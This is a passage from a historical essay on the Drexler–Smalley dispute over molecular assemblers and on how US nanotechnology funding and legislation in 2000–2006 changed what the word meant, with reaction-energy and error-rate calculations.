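The electrons that bind atoms together respond to every atom nearby, so moving one atom changes the forces on its neighbours. Smalley estimated that 5 to 15 atoms take part in an ordinary reaction, all within about a nanometre. An arm that controls only the incoming atom leaves the others free to rearrange in unwanted ways. Controlling all of them would take a finger for each atom, and the fingers would not fit in that space because they are made of atoms too.

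Smalley was right about the electrons, but wrong to claim that every atom needs its own finger. Chemists routinely get the product they expect from an ordinary flask without holding any of the atoms, because existing bonds keep most atoms in place and the rest move towards arrangements of lower energy. Freitas and Merkle, who had both signed the 2001 rebuttal, add that many reactions involve just two reactants. One can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other, as Lee and Ho had done with carbon monoxide and iron. Freitas and Merkle also suggest that if space near the tip turns out to be too tight, ordinary chemistry could make blocks of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, and the machine would only have to join them.

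A machine does need the wanted reaction to be much easier than every alternative. In the standard rate formula, if two outcomes differ only in the height of their energy barriers, the wrong one occurs e^(−ΔE/kT) times as often as the right one, where ΔE is the difference between the barriers. At room temperature this gives:

| Wrong outcomes | Difference in barriers needed (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 |
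| 1 in 10⁸ | 11 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 21 |

Drexler's smallest assembler design could tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations, so it would need a difference of about 11 kilocalories per mole. Breaking a single bond between two carbon atoms takes roughly 83. A difference of 11 is well within what chemistry allows, but requiring it at every step is demanding, and a chemist used to yields of 99% has reason to doubt that many reactions would meet it. Chemists can calculate or measure the difference for any specific reaction, but Smalley named none in his essay. He argued against a machine that grips loose atoms, which Drexler had disowned eleven years earlier in his reply to Garfinkel.

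### Sticky fingers

The second objection, which Garfinkel had also raised, is closer to a real difficulty. A tool that grips its cargo weakly may drop it early, and one that grips strongly may not release it when the arm pulls back.

Smalley wrote that release "will often be impossible", and a few lines later that the problem cannot be avoided. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. If release is often impossible, a designer has to look for the cases where it is possible. The ribosome is one such case, since it releases each protein when the chain is finished. Freitas and Merkle argue that a fundamental problem would have ruled out the ribosome too.

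Drexler's side also offered a specific reaction. In the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, Merkle described how a tool could place one carbon atom on diamond, based on calculations that he and a colleague had published in 1998. A double bond holds the carbon atom to the tool. It consists of a sigma bond, which lies along the line between the two atoms, and a weaker pi bond, which exists only while the two ends are turned the same way. The arm lowers the carbon onto a pair of atoms on the diamond surface, where it bonds without crossing an energy barrier. Twisting the tool by 90 degrees breaks the pi bond. The arm then pulls away, which breaks the sigma bond and leaves the carbon on the surface.

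This answers the objection directly by explaining how the tool would let go. But it is a design analysis of a single step, and nobody had made the tool by 2003. Smalley could have argued that the carbon would come away with the tool or that the surface would rearrange. He never discussed the reaction in print with Drexler.

### Whitesides and the living cell

George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who had expressed doubts about Drexler's ideas in 1999, published a critique, *The Once and Future Nanomachine* (2001), in the same issue of *Scientific American*. He also thought an assembler's jaws would be too big and too sticky, and compared them to fingers building a watch out of parts covered in glue. He added that pulling a carbon atom away from its neighbours takes a lot of energy and putting it in place releases a lot, so the machine would need both power and cooling.

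Building a gram of diamond from separate carbon atoms would release about 60 kilojoules of heat. Spread over an hour, that is 17 watts, about as much as a small light bulb gives off. Building a kilogram an hour would release 17 kilowatts, which would be a serious cooling problem for a desktop machine. Starting from molecules that already contain some of the bonds would reduce the heat. So the energy problem limits how fast a nanofactory could run, but it is no reason to think one is impossible.

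Whitesides was more persuasive on biology. He thought the cell's method of making chains that fold themselves was probably the most efficient possible, and that artificial nanomachines might end up closely resembling the cell's. That is a good reason to start research with proteins, as Drexler himself had proposed in 1981, but it doesn't rule out stiffer machines later. Whitesides called the assembler unworkable "from the vantage of a chemist" and, unlike Smalley, presented this as an opinion. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow, replied to both chemists, according to the Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American*.

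### The open letters

On 16 April 2003 Drexler sent Smalley an open letter, with copies to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. He accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He wrote that his proposal was, "and always has been", to guide chemistry by positioning reactive molecules, which did not require what he called "Smalley fingers". He asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review, and closed by citing Smalley's 2000 remark that a scientist who calls something impossible is probably wrong.

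Drexler had a strong case, but "always has been" overstated it. He had admitted to Garfinkel that his language sometimes suggested otherwise, and a reader who knew only *Engines of Creation* could easily have pictured tiny hands picking up atoms.

Smalley promised a reply but had not sent one by July, when Drexler pressed him again in *Toward closure* (2003). Drexler compared three of Smalley's statements. In 1999 Smalley had told a Senate committee that people would learn to build "one atom at a time". In 2001 he had written that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers". In March 2003 he had told the President's science advisers that the ultimate nanotechnology builds one atom at a time "with molecular perfection". Drexler asked whether this meant Smalley had withdrawn his objection.

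These statements are compatible. Someone can hope for products in which every atom is in its proper place and still think a robot arm is the wrong way to make them. Drexler relied on a similar distinction, between controlling where each atom ends up and grabbing each one separately. Both men used phrases such as "atom by atom" loosely, and each read the other's in the less favourable sense.

### Enzymes and water

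Baum (2003) introduced the four pieces, which appeared together on 1 December 2003 in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. The first was Drexler's April letter.

Smalley's reply began with an apology for any offence and credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his own work in nanotechnology. He was glad that Drexler agreed about the fingers. He then extended the argument from atoms to molecules, saying that a molecule would need even more fingers because it contains several atoms. This argument has the same flaw as the earlier one, because the bonds inside a molecule already hold its atoms together.

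Smalley based a new objection on Drexler's statement that "like enzymes and ribosomes, proposed assemblers neither have nor need" such fingers. He took this to mean that an assembler would use something like enzymes, and asked where they would come from and how the machine would choose the right one and replace a damaged one. Enzymes work only in water, he argued, so they cannot make anything that water destroys. Biology has never produced a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. A machine limited to wet chemistry therefore could not build a laser or a computer memory, and one that worked without water would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

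Smalley had misread Drexler's sentence, which said only that assemblers, like enzymes, have no fingers. Smalley's question was still a good one. Much of an enzyme's catalytic ability comes from the many atoms around its active site, which hold the reactants and lower the energy barrier to the reaction. Water helps fold the enzyme into the shape that puts those atoms in place. A dry machine would need some other way to do the same things.

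Smalley was wrong, however, that every enzyme needs liquid water. The Foresight Institute pointed out that Alexander Klibanov and a colleague had shown in 1984 that many enzymes also work in organic solvents without water, and that some even act on vapours. But these results don't provide the dry chemistry that Drexler needed, because an enzyme moved into a solvent is still a soft protein that a cell made in water, and it still can't build silicon.

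### Conveyors and a short list

Drexler's second letter described a factory in which conveyors would carry molecular parts, computers would control the work, and positioning devices of various sizes would join small parts into larger ones. Only the smallest devices would carry out chemical reactions, by holding one reactive molecule against another. The factory would contain "no enzymes, no living cells", and no roaming robots. Redundant parts would take over when others failed.

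Most of this concerned the factory, but Drexler also briefly answered Smalley's question about the chemistry. He argued that groups of atoms fixed next to the reactive site could reproduce the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. Positioning could hold two molecules in the best arrangement while they vibrated against each other more than a trillion times a second, and would keep them away from anything else they might react with. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the conditions or choose a different target. Drexler also mentioned chemical vapour deposition, in which reactive gases leave a solid film on a surface. Manufacturers already used it to make diamond and semiconductors without liquid water, so at least part of Smalley's "vast area" was already familiar. But the gas reacts all over the surface, and nobody had shown that a tool could do the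 same chemistry at one chosen site after another.

Drexler also claimed that, for suitably chosen reactants, the reactions would be as reliable as switching in a digital computer. This depends on which reactants are suitable, and he listed none. He said the analysis in *Nanosystems* had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", but here, as in his remark at the 1998 conference, he treated silence as agreement.

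Smalley replied that Drexler had stopped talking about chemistry and gone back to his "mechanical world". His best objection was that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work reliably could be "anything but a very, very short list".

This is an objection to what Drexler actually proposed. Smalley granted that some positioned reactions would work but questioned how much anyone could build with them. He supported this only with his general experience as a chemist, so it was an informed assertion rather than an argument. He also didn't say how long the list of workable reactions had to be. The ribosome builds every protein in nature with a single kind of bond. Diamond is almost entirely carbon, usually with hydrogen at its surface, so a fairly short list might be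 enough to build machine parts from it. A short list would rule out the promise of "virtually any stable pattern" in *Engines of Creation* but might leave a more modest machine possible.

Smalley wrote that Drexler, having failed to provide a working strategy, must "implicitly concur" that the idea could not work. Nothing in Drexler's letters supports that. Drexler had outlined a strategy, essentially his 1981 route from molecular machines in solution to stiffer ones, but neither man examined the hard step between the two.

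### Frightened children

The last two paragraphs of the exchange were about children's fears rather than chemistry. Smalley had recently spoken to about 700 pupils at schools near Houston and read the best 30 of their essays on why they were "nanogeeks". Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the pupils were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he called on other chemists to show children that there would be no such monster.

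These fears had been part of the dispute for some time. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had warned in *Wired* about technologies that could copy themselves, and in 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about a swarm of nanobots. Baum wrote that Smalley believed talk of such dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* quotes earlier remarks in which he defended the US research programme and called nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy". Drexler, too, argued from consequences, writing that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

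Fear affected which version of the idea Drexler and Smalley argued about, though it had no bearing on whether the idea would work. Drexler had just written that his factories contained no roaming nanobots, yet Smalley finished by denouncing the nanobot. Smalley had some excuse, because *Engines of Creation* had described dangerous replicators and a nanofactory was still supposed to be able to build more nanofactories. But a factory bolted to a desk and supplied with special chemicals is much less frightening than a robot that can feed itself from its surroundings. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who took Drexler's side, describes another safeguard in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*. If every machine takes its instructions from one central transmitter, switching off the transmitter stops them all from copying themselves.

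### Bueno's two standards

The philosopher Otávio Bueno, in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, argued that the letters settled nothing because the two men had different standards for a solution. Drexler, an engineer, wanted to show that a design breaks no known physical law, even if nobody can build it yet, while Smalley, a chemist, wanted effects that someone could produce and control in a laboratory. Bueno calls their views incommensurable, meaning that the two men shared no standard for judging either view without assuming what was in dispute.

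The letters partly support this. Smalley asked which reactions would work, and Drexler mostly described how the factory would be organised. Each seems to have thought the other had avoided the main question.

Bueno goes further and says that Drexler used mechanical theories while Smalley used chemical ones, but both men relied on the same chemistry. Drexler appealed to transition-state theory, the standard account of how molecules cross an energy barrier. Smalley wrote that reactants must follow a "reaction coordinate", the path over that barrier. They disagreed about how many reactions would work. Bueno also says that Drexler answered neither side of Smalley's dilemma about wet and dry machines. Drexler's answer was thin, but his sentences on fixed groups of atoms and vapour deposition address the dry side.

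Smalley also did not apply the laboratory standard that Bueno attributes to him. It would have been reasonable to ask for a demonstration before believing in assemblers, but Smalley claimed to know that they were impossible, and proving that requires an argument that covers every design. Freitas and Merkle, like Garfinkel before them, stress how hard such a proof would be.

Bueno proposed scientific instruments as common ground between Drexler and Smalley. Both accepted that nobody could build an assembler without instruments that control matter at the molecular scale, and Bueno concluded that Smalley was justified in asking for detectable results. That demand is fair if someone claims that a machine can be built with known methods, but too strict if they claim only that it is physically possible, because people can sometimes work that out long before the instruments exist.

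### The missing test

One of the magazine's illustrations, which Drexler supplied, showed the approach, twist and pull of a version of Merkle's reaction that the two men could have tested. Neither mentioned it in his letters. They could have asked chemists whom both trusted to calculate every competing reaction, and agreed beforehand how large a difference in barriers would count as success. A laboratory could then have tried to make the tool. Outsiders would have learned more from either result than from the letters, although a failure would not have ruled out all assemblers and a success would have proved only that one reaction works.

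Drexler twice asked for an independent review, and Smalley ignored these requests in his final letter. But Drexler didn't say what finding would make him give up, and he presented the review as a first step in a programme whose physical principles he already considered sound. Smalley asked to hear about the "new chemistry" without saying what would satisfy him.

The format may have made agreement less likely. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) studied the role of *Chemical & Engineering News* and similar publications, which carry technical knowledge beyond the research journals. They argue that these publications recruited Drexler and Smalley to turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposing views. A point-and-counterpoint feature suits people who think assemblers are either possible or impossible, but has no obvious place for a chemist who thinks that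 twenty reactions might work and wants to find out which ones do.

Readers had little to go on except the two men's reputations. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, asked how the public was supposed to judge when such experts totally disagreed, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nature editor-in-chief on molecular nanotech*. In *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003), the journalist Howard Lovy judged that Smalley had "won in the public arena". Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which supported Drexler's ideas, thought Smalley had lost because he now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but Smalley had already said this in 1997. He and Drexler had still not agreed on a test when Smalley died in October 2005.

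## 2000–2005: public funding and the changed meaning of nanotechnology

At Caltech on 21 January 2000, President Bill Clinton announced a national programme of nanotechnology research. He repeated the question Feynman had asked there forty years earlier about arranging atoms one by one. He then gave three examples of what the research might produce, none of which needed an assembler: a material ten times as strong as steel and much lighter, a device the size of a sugar cube that could store the Library of Congress, and a test that could find a tumour only a few cells across.

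Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), had proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) to the White House the year before. About a dozen federal agencies coordinate their plans under the NNI, but each runs its own research.

### What Congress was told

The programme grew quickly. The House Science Committee's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, a report on the House's bill, puts funding at $464 million for fiscal year 2001 and the President's request for 2004 at $849 million. Congress then put the programme into law with the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which authorised about $3.68 billion for five agencies from 2005 to 2008, including $3.2 billion for the NSF and the Department of Energy. Congress still had to vote the money each year. The total also left out defence and medical research, so actual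 spending could be higher. The New Atlantis expected actual spending to pass $1 billion in 2005, while the amount authorised for the five agencies would not pass that level until 2008.

In the House debate of 7 May 2003, politicians described the research in grand terms (Congressional Record, 2003). Several members cited an NSF forecast of a $1 trillion market by 2015. Ralph Hall of Texas said that materials could soon be "fashioned atom by atom". Nick Smith of Michigan spoke of small rockets hunting through the bloodstream and of average lifespans of 120 years within three decades. The committee gave sunscreen as its example of a product already on sale.

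Adam Keiper argued in The New Atlantis that politicians believed they were investing in Drexler's version of nanotechnology. Some may have believed this. Michael Burgess of Texas foresaw a move "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". But many people, including Smalley, used "atom by atom" loosely, so a member of Congress who used the phrase need not have had a particular method in mind. The speeches are good evidence that Congress hoped for a revolution, but not that it had chosen between Drexler's route and the others.

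### A definition by size

The NNI defined nanotechnology as research on structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres that have new properties because they are so small. Drexler had used the word for a way of making things, but he had no exclusive claim to it. According to MIT Technology Review, the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined it in 1974 for very precise machining.

Grouping things by size makes scientific sense. Atoms at a surface behave differently from atoms inside, and small particles have proportionally more surface. If the surface layer of a round particle is 0.3 nanometres thick, that layer holds about 0.6% of the atoms in a particle 300 nanometres across, 6% in one of 30 nanometres and 49% in one of 3 nanometres. The smallest particles can therefore melt at lower temperatures than a larger lump of the same material, and can speed up reactions that the lump would not. Electrons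 confined in such a small space also behave differently, which is why the colour of some semiconductor particles depends on their size.

But the definition also covered much existing research. Chemists had been making catalysts with nanometre-sized pores and particles for decades, and the chip industry was about to shrink the smallest features of its transistors below 100 nanometres. In MIT Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (1999), the materials scientist Richard Siegel counted the magnetic films in computer disk drives, some only a few atoms thick, as an early success. He added that most such materials still came from traditional chemical synthesis. A chemist who had studied catalysts throughout the 1990s could apply for nanotechnology money in 2001 without changing the research.

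The trillion-dollar forecast relied on this broad meaning. In 2001, Roco and William Bainbridge, also of the NSF, attributed about $300 billion of it to semiconductors and $180 billion to medicines. Those industries could meet the forecast without anyone building a molecular machine. The physicist Jones (2011) argues in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* that the rise of nanotechnology was not really the emergence of a new scientific field.

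This resembles Bijker's closure by redefinition, except that the two sides never agreed that the old question was badly posed. The funded researchers took over the word "nanotechnology", and Drexler's supporters had to find new terms, such as "molecular manufacturing" and, briefly, "zettatechnology". After that, how well a nanotechnology product performed was no longer evidence for or against Drexler's claims.

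### Bill Joy's warning

Less than three months after Clinton's speech, *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large industrial sites, but he feared that small groups could misuse genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with little more than knowledge. He also feared that these technologies might copy themselves. Joy proposed "relinquishment", in which people would agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies and would limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

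Much of the danger Joy described came from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. Drexler had imagined a machine that copied itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion of them. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler added that they would run out of chemicals long before then. He was more worried about machines that could feed on living matter, a danger that became known as "grey goo".

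Joy wrote that he had not expected nanotechnology to work soon until the summer of 1999, when a physicist told him that electronic components made of single molecules were becoming practical. That was a reason to expect smaller computers, but little evidence about whether a machine could copy itself. Because "nanotechnology" had such a broad meaning, ordinary research had benefited from the promise of Drexler's machines, and now people could associate it with the machines' dangers too.

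The essay was awkward for the NNI's advocates because Congress had not yet approved the first budget. They could reply that people would be able to control self-replicating machines, or that nobody could build them. Smalley, the programme's best-known scientific spokesman, argued in 2001 that nobody could. The Foresight Institute maintains that he did so because he feared for the funding.

The order of events only partly supports this. Smalley had raised his objections about fingers in 1997, and *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* shows that he and others were distancing themselves from Drexler a year before Joy's essay. In it, Mark Reed, the head of electrical engineering at Yale, complained that there had been "no experimental verification for any of Drexler's ideas". But Smalley called assemblers impossible only after Joy's essay. He did worry about public support, as Baum reported,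 though he may also have become more confident about the chemistry.

Drexler, too, had reason to play down the danger of grey goo. The New Atlantis' *Notes & Briefs* quotes a paper in which he and Chris Phoenix described manufacturing systems that would be "no more mobile than a desktop printer". They hoped to shift attention to weapons and economic disruption.

### Two versions of a study

In 2003 supporters of molecular nanotechnology came close to getting the official review they had long wanted. Sherwood Boehlert of New York and Mike Honda of California introduced the House bill in February. In April the president of the Foresight Institute testified at a Science Committee hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. On 1 May David Wu of Oregon proposed that the National Academy of Sciences study whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and the committee agreed by voice vote.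 It also accepted a proposal by Brad Sherman of California for a separate safety study that would cover self-replicating machines. The House passed the bill six days later.

The Senate was working on a different bill. The American Institute of Physics noted that it would set up two research centres in place of the two studies in the House bill, so Congress had to reconcile the two bills. By 30 October a new Senate draft included a study of "molecular self-assembly", a federal official told the journalist Howard Lovy (*Why won't we take that one small step?*, NanoBot, 2003). The Senate passed its final version on 18 November and the House accepted it two days later. President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December, two days after the exchange between Drexler and Smalley appeared.

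| | House bill, May 2003 | Law, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the study | Molecular manufacturing | Molecular self-assembly |
| State of the technology and main barriers | Required | Not mentioned |
| Review of relevant research | Required | Not mentioned |
| Consensus on feasibility, as far as possible | Required | Not mentioned |
| Timetable and research agenda, if feasible | Required | Not mentioned |
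| Self-replicating machines | In a separate study of safety | In a separate study of responsible development |

### The easier question

In self-assembly, molecules move randomly and stick together where their shapes and charges match, until they settle into the arrangement with the lowest free energy. Soap films and the protein shells of many viruses form this way. Chemists choose the molecules and the conditions but, unlike an assembler, do not position the molecules.

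Chemists were already using self-assembly in 2003, so its feasibility was not in doubt. In their newsletter *TNT Weekly*, the nanotechnology consultants Harper and Holister compared the study to one on whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick.

A positive answer about self-assembly is also little evidence about positioned chemistry, because self-assembly usually depends on weak bonds. A part that lands in the wrong place has to come loose and attach elsewhere. At room temperature, a bond of strength E in a molecule vibrating 10¹³ times a second breaks after roughly 10⁻¹³ × e^(E/kT) seconds. A bond of 15 kilocalories per mole lasts about a hundredth of a second. A bond between two carbon atoms, at 83 kilocalories per mole, lasts about 10⁴⁰ years. Parts that bonded like the atoms in diamond would stay wherever they first stuck, so a builder would have to put them in the right place the first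 time.

The new question still had some value. Chemists had assembled only fairly simple structures, and it was unclear how complicated a device they could make this way. Drexler's 1981 plan also began with protein parts that would assemble themselves in water, so an answer would have helped with his first step. It would not have helped with the step from those soft machines to stiff ones, where he had the least evidence.

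Dropping the four other requirements may have mattered as much as changing the study's subject. A panel required to list the main barriers would have had to discuss particular reactions and tools, which Drexler and Smalley had mostly avoided. But the House text described molecular manufacturing only as making materials and devices "at the molecular scale", so a panel could have counted ordinary chemistry as molecular manufacturing and concluded that it was feasible.

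### Who asked for the change

The best evidence comes from Nathan Tinker, executive vice president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association for nanotechnology companies. Tinker told Lovy that the Alliance's leaders had spoken to Senator John McCain's staff in the autumn of 2003. They had objected to the House's plan for a feasibility study and said the government should concentrate on areas with fairly clear market potential in the next 15 years or so. Rawstern (2003) includes the passage in a collection of reactions to the law, in *Molecular Nanotechnology*.

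This is strong evidence that the Alliance lobbied against the study. Tinker was describing his own organisation's actions, and he named the senator and gave the reason. He also contradicted his colleague Mark Modzelewski, the Alliance's executive director, who had publicly ridiculed the idea that "some devious cabal" had removed the study.

The evidence that the lobbying caused the change is weaker. McCain chaired the committee responsible for the Senate bill and, according to the Congressional Record, co-sponsored an amendment to it in November. The Alliance also had influence. Forman's *Murdock to make business bigger part of NBA's strategy* quotes its incoming head crediting Modzelewski and Tinker with building support for the law. But the new wording existed by 30 October, and Tinker did not say whether the meeting came before that date. The Senate might have dropped the House's study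 without any lobbying, since its own bill had never included one. Tinker also listed self-replicating machines among the Alliance's objections, yet the reference to them stayed in the law.

Harper and Holister first thought that somebody had confused self-assembly with assemblers. In NanoBot's *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003), Lovy replied that the wording was not a mistake. A week later Harper and Holister agreed with him, citing unnamed sources. Modzelewski's remarks also make a mix-up less likely. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes him as telling *US News* that "we already know what the bill asks for is possible". He added that, knowing who was influencing the study, he doubted it would cover molecular manufacturing. His remarks show that he understood the effect of the wording and was happy with it, but they don't establish that he wrote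 it.

### What each side stood to gain

Researchers and companies had money at stake. Smalley ran a new $33 million nanotechnology centre at Rice University. In 2002, according to the American Institute of Physics' *New Nanotechnology Bill Introduced*, Modzelewski told senators that the programme must extend "from the lab to the boardroom". A company selling stain-resistant trousers or better sunscreen had little to gain from a study of machines that might be decades away, and it could lose a lot of business if customers connected its products with grey goo.

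Politicians were nervous about this too. Hall reminded the House that public fears had already held back nuclear power, genetically modified food and stem cell therapies. He wanted researchers to investigate possible harms openly and not just ask for trust. The Alliance preferred to keep the more alarming possibilities out of the discussion. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who supported research on molecular manufacturing, offered a charitable explanation. He suggested that the Alliance expected people to be calmer about advanced nanotechnology once they were used to the simple kind, but he thought the strategy would fail.

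Reputation also mattered. Modzelewski claimed that the "legitimate scientific community" had no interest in Drexler's ideas. Harper and Holister's informal impression, which the Foresight Institute quotes, was that scientists were very sceptical but rarely dismissed the ideas outright, and that most knew little about them. A scientist in that position could safely avoid the subject, but would risk some embarrassment by taking it seriously.

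Drexler's supporters also had incentives. The Foresight Institute depended on donors and on interest in its conferences and Drexler's books, and a desktop factory attracts more donors and interest than a single reaction on a cold surface. Drexler joked in 1998 that he had never been turned down for a federal grant because he had never applied for one. Without a laboratory, he and his colleagues could not produce the results chemists wanted, but they also did not risk a failed experiment. They would have benefited from a favourable study because, under the House bill, the panel was to recommend a research agenda if it found molecular manufacturing feasible. But by asking for the study, they risked an official finding against them.

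These incentives are a reason to examine each side's claims carefully, but we can't use them to determine who was right, since a chemist with a grant to protect may still be correct about how many reactions would work.

Kevin Ausman of Smalley's university said in *Support for nanobots shrinking* (2003) that nobody was working on Drexler's machines experimentally or had "the beginning of a coherent plan" to achieve them. The lack of experiments was a fair reason to withhold money from a large research programme, but a poor reason to cancel the study the House had proposed, which was meant to find out whether such a plan was possible and what it would need.

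### Boundaries and visioneers

Kaplan and Radin interpret the dispute as boundary work, a sociologists' term for deciding what counts as real science and who may speak for it. They argue that this was highly political because the outcome affected funding and legislation. Their interpretation fits the events of 2003 well. Modzelewski argued against the study by calling its subject science fiction and offered no chemical argument. If Congress accepted that label, nobody needed to examine the chemistry.

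Kaplan and Radin also say that media coverage of the debate influenced policy and research. The exchange of 1 December 2003 came too late to affect the law, since Congress had finished its work on 20 November. Smalley's 2001 article or Drexler's reputation by then could have influenced it, but their influence is harder to trace than that of a meeting with a senator's staff.

The historian W. Patrick McCray follows Drexler over a longer period in *The Visioneers* (2012). McCray uses "visioneers" to mean people who imagine a radically different technological future, do some of the engineering needed to support it and work hard to recruit others. Drexler had learned this approach in the 1970s from the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who designed and promoted space colonies. In McCray's account, Drexler helped create public excitement about nanotechnology but lost control of the subject once governments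 and established scientists took it up.

Drexler inspired some researchers, including Smalley and the protein designer Pabo. Keiper wrote that without Drexler the government would certainly not have been spending billions on nanotechnology. That claim is much harder to establish, because the NNI's founders could also point to the scanning tunneling microscope, carbon nanotubes and the chip industry's need for smaller parts. Drexler's proposal got very little of the programme's money, whatever he contributed to its popularity. The New Atlantis wrote in 2005 that virtually all the federal funding had gone to other nanoscale research.

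## 2004–2008: expert panels and the demand for experiments

In June 2003, a few months before Congress dropped its study of molecular manufacturing, the British government asked the Royal Society (Britain's academy of sciences) and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review nanotechnology. Their working group published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* in July 2004. Most of it concerned nearer-term questions, such as whether nanoparticles harm health and how regulators should treat them. A short annex dealt with self-replicating mechanical robots and grey goo. The group found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or in industry.

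The group was right if it meant experiments, since no laboratory had built any part of such a machine. But journals had published design analyses, including Merkle and Freitas's 2003 calculations for a tool to place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. The group may have found these analyses unconvincing, but it would have been useful to know why. The lack of interest is weaker evidence, because many scientists avoided the subject for reasons unrelated to chemistry.

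The annex also addressed an old version of the proposal. By 2004, according to the Foresight Institute, Drexler and Phoenix were stressing the advantages of desktop factories over self-copying microscopic machines. In *Engines of Distortion*, a letter to Lovy's blog, Drexler (2005) complained that the report twice misstated his views and cited publications in which he had written the opposite. He didn't identify the passages. Even if the group was right about robots, a desktop factory and a single positioned reaction each needed a separate judgement.

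### The committee widens its question

The National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, conducted the American review. The 2003 law required it to evaluate the whole NNI and determine whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for making materials and devices. The Council appointed 23 people, including physicists, chemists, business consultants, a lawyer and a pastor. One member, Peter Diamandis, had founded the X Prize for private spaceflight and advised the Foresight Institute. Another, Edward Moran, ran the New York branch of the NanoBusiness Alliance, whose leaders had lobbied against the original study. George Whitesides, the chemist who had called assemblers unworkable, was an outside reviewer of the draft.

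The committee held a public workshop in Washington from 9 to 11 February 2005. Keiper (2005), in *Molecular manufacturing back on the table*, reports that two government officials opened it by urging members to concentrate on a few subjects relevant to the NNI. The members refused. One of them, the biomaterials researcher Alan Goldstein, said that if they were not going to look into molecular manufacturing, "we can all go home!" Their refusal widened the question again after Congress had narrowed it in 2003.

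Phoenix told the committee that molecular manufacturing deserved the same respect as quantum computing, because neither had got past toy demonstrations. An unsigned commenter under Keiper's article disagreed, noting that researchers had already run quantum algorithms in the laboratory and that British funders were putting £10.5 million into a single programme. Nobody had carried out even one basic step of mechanosynthesis with the tools described in *Nanosystems*, and the commenter knew of no experimental programme to attempt it.

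On the second day, Drexler showed an animation of a desktop nanofactory and admitted an enormous gap between present tools and the ones it would need. Don Eigler, who had moved the xenon atoms at IBM, called molecular manufacturing "supposition, or speculation" and compared its supporters to ancient Greeks imagining flight with feathers and wax. Keiper's *Molecules, machines and miracles* (2005) attributes the technical objection to Peter Cummings of Vanderbilt University, who had studied how random fluctuations might make a tiny machine run backwards. Cummings conceded that this was "not a showstopper".

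Committee members then asked the panel what the next steps should be, and what they would do with unlimited resources. Only Drexler answered the second question. He wanted better tools, demonstrations that parts could be assembled and would move, and a first machine similar to a ribosome. These are sensible areas of research, but by Keiper's account in *Molecular manufacturing* (2005), he didn't name a reaction to try first. Thomas Hartwick, a committee member who had spent his career in aerospace, said it drove him crazy when people made computations without considering the problems of manufacturing (Keiper 2005).

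On the last day, the communication scholar David Berube estimated that molecular manufacturing was at least 50 years away, while Neil Jacobstein of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing expected it "a lot sooner". According to Keiper (2005), Drexler closed by saying that a large weight of evidence from detailed quantitative analysis showed large-scale molecular manufacturing to be feasible. The committee therefore had to decide how much calculations could prove about a factory whose parts nobody had tested.

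### Errors without correction

One chapter of the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) addresses the question set in law, whether self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing materials and devices. The committee concluded that it was feasible for materials such as semi-permeable membranes and simple devices such as medical sensors, because manufacturers already made them that way. It did not extend this conclusion to complicated products, because simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes.

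If each part has a small chance p of ending up in the wrong place, a product with N parts comes out perfect with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN). With one error in 10,000, the results are:

| Number of parts | Share of products with no errors |
|---|---|
| 55 (about the number of proteins in a bacterial ribosome) | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
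| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ |

Chemists cannot make p as small as they like. The parts move into place by jiggling at random, which sometimes leaves them in the wrong places. Cooling the mixture reduces the errors but soon makes assembly too slow. Using a few very different parts also helps, because a wrong fit then has much higher energy, but it limits what chemists can build.

The committee pointed out that factories and living cells avoid the problem by sorting and purifying at each stage. Suppose a process makes modules of 1,000 parts and throws away the faulty 10%. If it then joins 1,000 good modules with the same error rate, 90% of the million-part products will be perfect. This requires a way to recognise faulty modules. The committee noted that complicated products therefore depend less on self-assembly alone and more on the information used to control each stage.

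This argument counts against simple self-assembly, the subject Congress had substituted, not against molecular manufacturing in particular. Drexler's arms would need error correction too, but he had always proposed to control each step. The committee concluded that its important task was to assess more sophisticated ways to build complex things from molecules, which it acknowledged are not usually called self-assembly.

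### What could not be predicted

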